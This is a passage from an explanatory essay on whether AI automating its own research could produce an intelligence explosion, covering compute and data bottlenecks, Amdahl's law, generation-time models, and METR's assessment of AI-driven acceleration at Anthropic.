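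The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching today's scale requires extrapolating the results across about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. The experiments also didn't test better data or anything introduced after 2023. They are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a large factor.

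*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a review of past advances and tests on a somewhat larger model. Three improvements that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates that the transformer made it 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, and that advances of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

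Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what this could mean. If C is the ability of an AI, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute, then

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose T is 10. Improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles ability, from 50 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 does nothing, because the laboratory doesn't have the compute to use them. A million AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and the models would get no better.

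Now suppose compute grows to 100 while the algorithms stay at 1,000. Ability jumps from 100 to 10,000. Someone who measured algorithmic progress by dividing ability by compute would see it rise from 10 to 100, and would credit researchers with a tenfold improvement even though they had discovered nothing. Growing compute could have inflated the historical estimates of r in this way.

Human researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for such methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these researchers expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to work on getting the most out of small models. If the number of chips were fixed, AIs doing the research would have a strong reason to do that work, and might find methods that people had overlooked.

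One figure in the same paper supports this reply. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so progress at a modest scale need not be slow. But training time also falls when a program keeps its chips busier, and the gains from doing that are limited. Matching an old model in less time is also probably easier than improving the best current model on the same chips.

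The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that scarcity can push a laboratory towards efficiency. It had limited access to advanced chips, yet it completed the final run of its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for one of Meta's Llama models. But DeepSeek still needed a lot of chips, and Josephson adds that its most important methods work best at large scale.

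### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought gives the most detailed case that AI researchers could overcome a shortage of compute, based mostly on four possibilities.

The researchers could learn more from small experiments. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size of a frontier model predict what will happen at full scale, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu include this in their analysis, but show that a fixed improvement in extrapolation raises the number of useful experiments only to a new fixed level. To keep progress accelerating on the same chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation.

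Extrapolating from small models has already led to expensive mistakes. In 2020 a team at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how to divide extra compute between larger models and more training text. Its advice favoured larger models too strongly, and a team at DeepMind corrected it two years later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the corrected advice made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale. Later work traced the error partly to the models' small size, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and to a poorly chosen training setting. More careful researchers might have avoided the last two problems without more chips.

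Small tests can overstate or understate how useful an idea will be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". By contrast, multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, offered little to the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but became important as models grew. An AI limited to small experiments would have to recognise such an idea by reasoning.

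Forethought argues that experiments close to frontier size can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world's chips can support has fallen over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than they would have used a few years ago. That growth weakens Forethought's argument, but Josephson thereby concedes that experiments well below frontier size can be enough.

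The second possibility is **experiments that use less compute**. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. This helps as long as experiments don't have to grow with frontier models. AIs doing the research could also watch every test and stop the bad ones early. If half of all tests are clearly failing after a tenth of their planned length, stopping them there saves 45% of the compute, enough to run about 1.8 times as many tests on the same budget.

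AIs doing research might also choose better experiments. If one test in twenty leads to an improvement, a perfect judge could find twenty times as many improvements with the same compute. Real judges are imperfect, so the gain would be less than twentyfold unless the AI also thought of better ideas to test. Eight human AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. These are only guesses from a few people, but they suggest that better judgement could matter a great deal even without more compute.

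Finally, some improvements **need almost no experiments**. An AI can rewrite the code that runs a model, then check within minutes that the new version gives the same results faster. It can also improve the tools a finished model uses without retraining the model. Forethought says it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid the compute shortage, because researchers would switch to whichever route worked best. This is a good reason not to apply one elasticity to all of AI research. However, each route may run out of improvements. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

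Forethought also suggests that, in principle, enough AI researchers could run experiments without chips by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. This can't help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers run on chips too, and they would need vastly more compute to work through the calculations this way than to run them directly.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and says the difference matters little in the early stages of an explosion. Going by the table above, it seems to matter fairly soon. With a thousand times as much thinking, research would be 10 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1.

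Forethought and its critics seem to disagree less about the likely outcome than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year, better software alone will improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. An essay published by Epoch AI predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of software progress on that scale. Both estimates are personal judgements.

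### Where would the data come from?

A model also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Human experts can write more examples, but these become less useful as AI overtakes the experts.

Synthetic data can greatly reduce the compute that training takes. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first. Copying from a larger model reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, and can't by itself improve on the best model.

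Exercises with verifiable rewards can make up for limited data, and an AI could build more of them. For example, it could take a working program, insert a subtle bug and keep the original tests. Another model then tries to repair the program, and the tests show whether it succeeded. The first AI doesn't have to be good at finding bugs, because it knows where it put this one. It can make the exercises harder as the other model improves.

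Designing better training data may be the most promising way for thinking to replace compute. Epoch AI discusses an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data. If so, AI researchers might speed up progress by designing better training exercises, without needing larger models. As evidence, the essay cites AI's improvement over the year to February 2026, when training compute hardly grew. But some of the gains from better data may also depend on scale, and nobody has measured how many do.

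Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefits to differ between stages of training. Removing bad text before pretraining seems to give a one-time boost, since a laboratory can't keep gaining from filtering the same internet. Exercises for post-training are easier to produce in large numbers, and developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

AI research produces much of its own data, because an agent can change a training program, run it and test the resulting model. A lack of data is more likely to hold AI back in other fields.

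In biology, for instance, an AI can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but someone has to test them on cells, animals and eventually people to find out whether they work. The results arrive slowly and are often ambiguous. A simulation could give faster feedback, but only on biology that people or AI already understand well enough to simulate. Better reasoning would help an AI choose which drug to test and learn more from each result, but it can't supply missing measurements. The strong conclusion requires AI to far surpass people in fields like this too, where it may have to wait for data.

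## How much do the slowest steps limit the whole?

Drug trials are an extreme case, but some steps in AI research also take a long time however well the researchers think. The sixth premise is that no such step limits the feedback loop.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work that fills 90 of them. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes 9 days. The other work still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 10 days, so it can't become more than ten times as fast unless the other work also speeds up.

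Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it can use extra processors. Set the original time to 1. If p is the share of the time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the new time is (1 − p) for the unchanged work plus p/s for the rest. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

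| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, replacing an AI that works 100 times as fast as they do with an infinitely fast one raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10 times. Automating more of the work then helps far more than making the AI faster, and the last steps to be automated matter most. Making the first 5% of a project instant cuts its total time by 5%, but making another 5% instant when 90% already is doubles the project's speed.

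The share in the formula is a share of time, which can differ greatly from the share of code AI writes or tasks it completes. An AI that wrote 80% of a laboratory's code would save much less than 80% of the researchers' time if they spent most of it waiting for experiments or debating what to try next.

The engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, science as a whole gets only about 65% faster. He calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay in the same proportions as AI improves. Researchers can often change those proportions. If analysis took almost no time, for example, they could do much more of it and run fewer slow experiments. Amdahl's law has the same form as a formula for substituting thinking for experiments, with the elasticity of substitution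 set at 0.5. Easier substitution would raise the limit on the overall speedup or remove it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore calculates how much AI can accelerate a field from three quantities: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

It also matters whether a slow step uses up someone's time or only involves waiting. If one senior researcher has to spend 10 days judging each project, the laboratory can't finish more than about 36 projects a year. If the 10 days are spent waiting for a training run, the laboratory can run 50 projects at once, provided it has enough chips. But it still has to wait 10 days before it can use one project's result in the next, and the feedback loop depends on using results this way.

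### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, with each improvement bigger than the last and no loss of efficiency as the loop runs. He expects AI to become central to its own development without meeting these conditions, so he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

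Lambert's first example of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts a test text, but a model that scores better isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. If he is right, an agent could quickly produce a model 97% as good as the best one and still have most of the work left to do.

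Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that the more we understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence includes the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because that figure depends on patent law and on what people do for a living as well as on how hard inventing is. The growth of research effort in the chip industry is better evidence that discoveries get harder.

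Friction alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Suppose that without friction, each unit of improvement in AI would produce 1.5 units in the next round. If friction wastes a fifth of that, 1.2 units remain and the improvements still grow each round. If it wastes half, 0.75 remain and they shrink. So Lambert's conclusion depends on friction being large or growing as AI improves. He expects it to grow, because more compute and more agents bring more loss and repetition. The experiments with teams of agents partly support this, since the returns to extra agents usually fell as teams grew.

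Some of the essay is out of date. In March Lambert found it hard to imagine language models making another big advance, and by November AI had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But a proof has one clear test of success, so this result doesn't show that AI can balance the many conflicting goals of training a model. Lambert also expected at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier, so he accepts something close to the modest conclusion.

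### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

A bottleneck may limit progress only temporarily. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Suppose people still do 10% of the research and AI does the rest instantly, so research runs ten times as fast as it did with people alone. Suppose also that each doubling of AI quality takes twice as much effort as the last. To keep progress steady, research speed must double with each doubling in quality, so the share of work left to people must fall from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and 1.25%. If the share falls faster than this, progress accelerates. If it gets stuck at 5%, research can never run at more than twenty times its original speed, and progress slows as discoveries get harder.

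The paper's model covers a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop: AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

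Growth in two fields can accelerate when both improve, even if neither field could accelerate alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discoveries by 0.8% and chip discoveries by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip discoveries by 0.8% and software discoveries by 0.4%. If only software improves, its growth rate falls, because the pace of discovery rises by less than the software does. If both improve by 1%, the pace in each field rises by 0.8% + 0.4% = 1.2%, so growth accelerates.

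The effects needn't be equal. As long as each field on its own falls short of 1, the condition for two fields is

effect of software on chips × effect of chips on software > software's shortfall × chips' shortfall

In the example, each shortfall is 0.2. The condition holds because 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16, which is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the test for a larger network is to put all the effects into a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself.

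In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. The model reached infinity within six years. This matters because 5% is so little, but it doesn't show that automating software research alone would be enough, since the simulated explosion also depends on progress in other fields. Six years is also much slower than the most dramatic forecasts.

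Lambert doubts that automation will get through the last and hardest parts of the work. He could still accept all of this mathematics, because the model only shows what happens if automation gets through those parts quickly. Chan and colleagues treat the result as indirect evidence and point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they would hold back the rest.

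### Temporary spurts

Even strong acceleration can stop when AI improves only part of what a laboratory needs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency cuts its compute to 25 units and the total from 100 to 75, so overall efficiency rises by 33%. The next doubling cuts the total to 62.5, a gain of 20%. The three doublings after that add roughly 11%, 6% and 3%. Even if the second process needed no compute, the first would still use 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double.

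If AI could improve the process that used 90 of the 100 units, the limit would be higher, and overall efficiency could rise almost tenfold before the gains ran out. At first, each improvement might make AI enough better at research to speed up the next one, and efficiency would rise just as it would at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The difference would appear only when the other process began to account for most of the resources still in use.

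If AI can then improve the first process too, a new spurt may begin before the old one has ended, and a series of spurts could add up to a long acceleration. If the first process is something like designing new architectures, which is expensive to test, the next spurt might not come for a long time.

### Infinity in four years

The most dramatic version of the argument assumes that no slow step remains. In Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion of 1985, AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. Ord presents the model with a first doubling of computing speed that takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

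2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the tenth doubling to take about 34 hours and the twentieth to take two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them. Thinking faster would shorten the design work but not, by itself, the time chips spend in the factory.

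The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if the speed doesn't double with each generation. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on, the total is about 3.3 years. But if they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

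Ord argues that whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends chiefly on how long each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Most models use equations that treat improvement as continuous, so a better AI starts contributing as soon as anyone discovers how to build it. In reality there is a delay. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. We can usually ignore steps that short, but in AI research each step may last months or years.

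By his main theorem, AI ability passes every finite level by a fixed date if and only if two conditions hold. The time per generation must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations must add up without limit. If either condition fails, meeting the other by a wide margin can't make up for it.

For example, suppose the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. AI's capability never becomes infinite, however much it improves in each round, because only a finite number of rounds will have finished by any given date. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into less than 20 months, and capability becomes infinite even if the gains shrink from 1 unit to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A slightly faster fall in the length of each round therefore matters more than an enormous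 difference in how much each round achieves.

Forecasts usually report doubling times, which can hide the generation time, or how long each round of improvement takes. A loop that doubles ability in each one-month round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in each two-month round. If the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

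### Growth that is explosive but finite

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, AI ability won't become infinite, but it could still grow faster than any exponential, which has a constant percentage growth rate. For example, AI might improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If this pattern continued for a year, AI would be about 310 times as good as at the start, but its ability would never become infinite, however long the pattern lasted.

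The delay between rounds can slow growth greatly at first and still allow it to become very fast soon afterward. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. In the continuous version of this rule, ability becomes infinite in the time of a single round. With separate rounds, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, ability has only reached 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite, but it passes three million after fifteen months.

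So the theorem is a good objection to predictions of infinite growth, which hardly anyone believes literally, but a much weaker one to predictions of an intelligence explosion. It is useful in practice because it shows where the continuous equations stop being reliable. In the accelerating case that Chan and colleagues work through, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about 16 days, and all later doublings together take less than two months. If those improvements needed a new three-month training run, the equation would have failed well before then.

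Ord describes how an explosion might unfold if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

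Suppose that each round doubles AI's ability and that the first three rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each later round also took half as long as the one before, ability would be infinite after two years. If rounds can't get shorter than three months, ability will be 16 times its starting level after two years and 256 times after three. It will keep growing sixteenfold every year until something else limits it.

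An intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself. Ord suggests that it might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or earlier because the AI that started it had some limitation it couldn't overcome. But he also warns that progress could be dangerous even if its growth curve kept the same shape. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

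### How long does a new model take?

The most important slow step in AI development appears to be the training run, which can take three months or more. In 2025 Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. If a generation takes 18 months and training takes three of those months, then by Amdahl's law, making everything else instant would produce new generations six times as often, and any further speedup would require shorter training.

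A laboratory could shorten its training runs by using better algorithms to train an equally good model in less time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought roughly estimates that, without retraining, software has to double in quality about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining raises this to six, because the laboratory uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger proportional increase.

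This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit software would actually reach.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
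|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs shorten first or AI can improve a great deal without retraining. These figures may still understate the delay, because the model lets a laboratory keep adding training to the same AI, so better algorithms help almost immediately. A laboratory that had to start from scratch would get nothing from a run until it ended. Ord also expects training times to reach a minimum eventually, which would end the faster-than-exponential phase.

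Epoch AI found in 2025 that training runs for frontier language models had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected the trend to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A laboratory that starts a run a month earlier gets an extra month of computation but is committed to older methods and chips.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for the same money, a combined improvement of about fourfold. If g is the natural logarithm of that yearly improvement, a run of T years gets T years of computation, but its algorithms and chips are worse by a factor of e^(gT) than those available when it ends. The result is best when T is 1/g, or about 8.6 months.

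The same formula suggests that an intelligence explosion would shorten training runs. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length for a run would fall to about one month, since a longer run would be out of date before it finished. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third of the computation of a three-month run, so algorithms would have to become three times as efficient to make up the difference. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, that takes a year, but at ten times that pace it would take about five weeks.

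### Improving a model without starting again

Laboratories can improve a model without a new pretraining run. They can repeat post-training, give the model better tools, or reduce the compute each copy needs so that more copies can work. Some of these changes take days or less. Forethought left them out of its model of AI progress but says they might allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

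Ord is more doubtful about the shortest loops. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, he expects the improvements to run out quickly. Post-training changes the model, so it should allow more improvement. Suppose the first two-week round of post-training makes a model 20% better at research, and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before. After 12 weeks the model is about 45% better, and further rounds would add almost nothing. The laboratory then needs a new base model to start again.

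Nobody outside the companies knows how quickly the gains from post-training shrink. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress, or on how much workarounds could help. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with verifiable rewards. Those figures would show whether generations are getting shorter and whether they are approaching a minimum length.

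Even if a training run always took three months, each new model could be a very large improvement on the last. A laboratory that made discoveries ten times as fast as today would collect 30 months' worth of them during each run. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, the next model would benefit from a roughly hundredfold gain. But until that model was ready, the AIs doing the research would still be running on the old one, and only post-training and better tools could improve their work.

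## Is AI already accelerating AI progress, and can that sustain itself?

If the argument is right, the combined effect of the six premises should already be visible. Researchers who use AI should be getting more done, and new models should be improving faster than before. Faster model improvement matters more as evidence because it shows the net gain after any slowdown from harder discoveries, scarce chips and slow steps.

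### Do researchers get more done?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The slowdown is out of date, because models have improved enormously since then and METR attributes part of it to inexperience with the tools. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because most of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

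By 2026 so many developers preferred to work with AI that METR could not run such a trial again. It instead surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both figures, think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, though they find the upward trend clear. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower outside estimate, that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast some time later.

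METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise never have done. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with an AI building a web page to display her experiments, and the page would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She can truthfully report that AI made her 20 times as fast. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the page, and the hour she did spend may have been worth no more to her research than any other hour.

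Counting code has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of their work is no faster, a standard economic formula gives

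gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

AI may also use more lines of code than a person would for the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the researcher's gain from 2.8 to about 2.1. Research also needs chips, which AI doesn't multiply. By another estimate that Kwa uses, even a gain of 2.8 would make research overall only about 1.8 times as fast. Under his assumptions, which others at METR disagree with, an eightfold increase in code can less than double the pace of research.

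The amount of AI labour doesn't measure how much faster models are improving either. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human staff, but that ratio only measures how much AI the company uses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company's data for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

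METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's own version, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scores 147 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) scores about 159. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, and dated them by when most employees got access.

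Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

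METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. Salvaggio objects that the evidence comes from tests with answers a computer can check, which are also the tasks that developers train models on most directly. The objection is fair, because an AI could get much better at such tests without getting better at choosing research directions.

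METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

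Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter either. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. It took no payment from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from any AI company, though the companies give it free use of their models.

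Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

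### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, in the spring of 2026, and this one-time jump in size could look like faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this explanation reasonable if only released models are counted. Unreleased models count against it, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump followed by a steeper slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. On that reading, progress has accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

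Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast, in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and nobody credited AI help with the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI help had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, the leading company should now be improving its models about four times as fast as the original trend. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once.

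METR's results partly support this. The acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer, and METR acknowledges that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. It also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration. It disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about why progress was still fast a year later. METR could compare the two explanations because it had seen internal data on reinforcement learning, but its reasons for preferring the AI explanation are redacted.

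AI is therefore probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, but it is much less certain that AI has doubled the pace. Some speedup is enough to support the modest conclusion.

### What a doubling would imply about the researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have far more than doubled the speed of the researchers. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much thinking.

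Cotra's range at this point is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the researchers need even more help to keep up the new pace, which raises the estimate to about ten. This would be as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, not as if each researcher had become a team of ten.

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. That is close to Cotra's ten, but both numbers are so rough that the agreement is weak evidence. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison across all developers, the same reasoning gives a little over three times as much thinking, instead of nine, before the adjustment for harder discoveries.

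### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

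OpenAI released the scores of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

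This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, since the ratio is so high partly because pretraining had barely improved before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had made its progress in post-training. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

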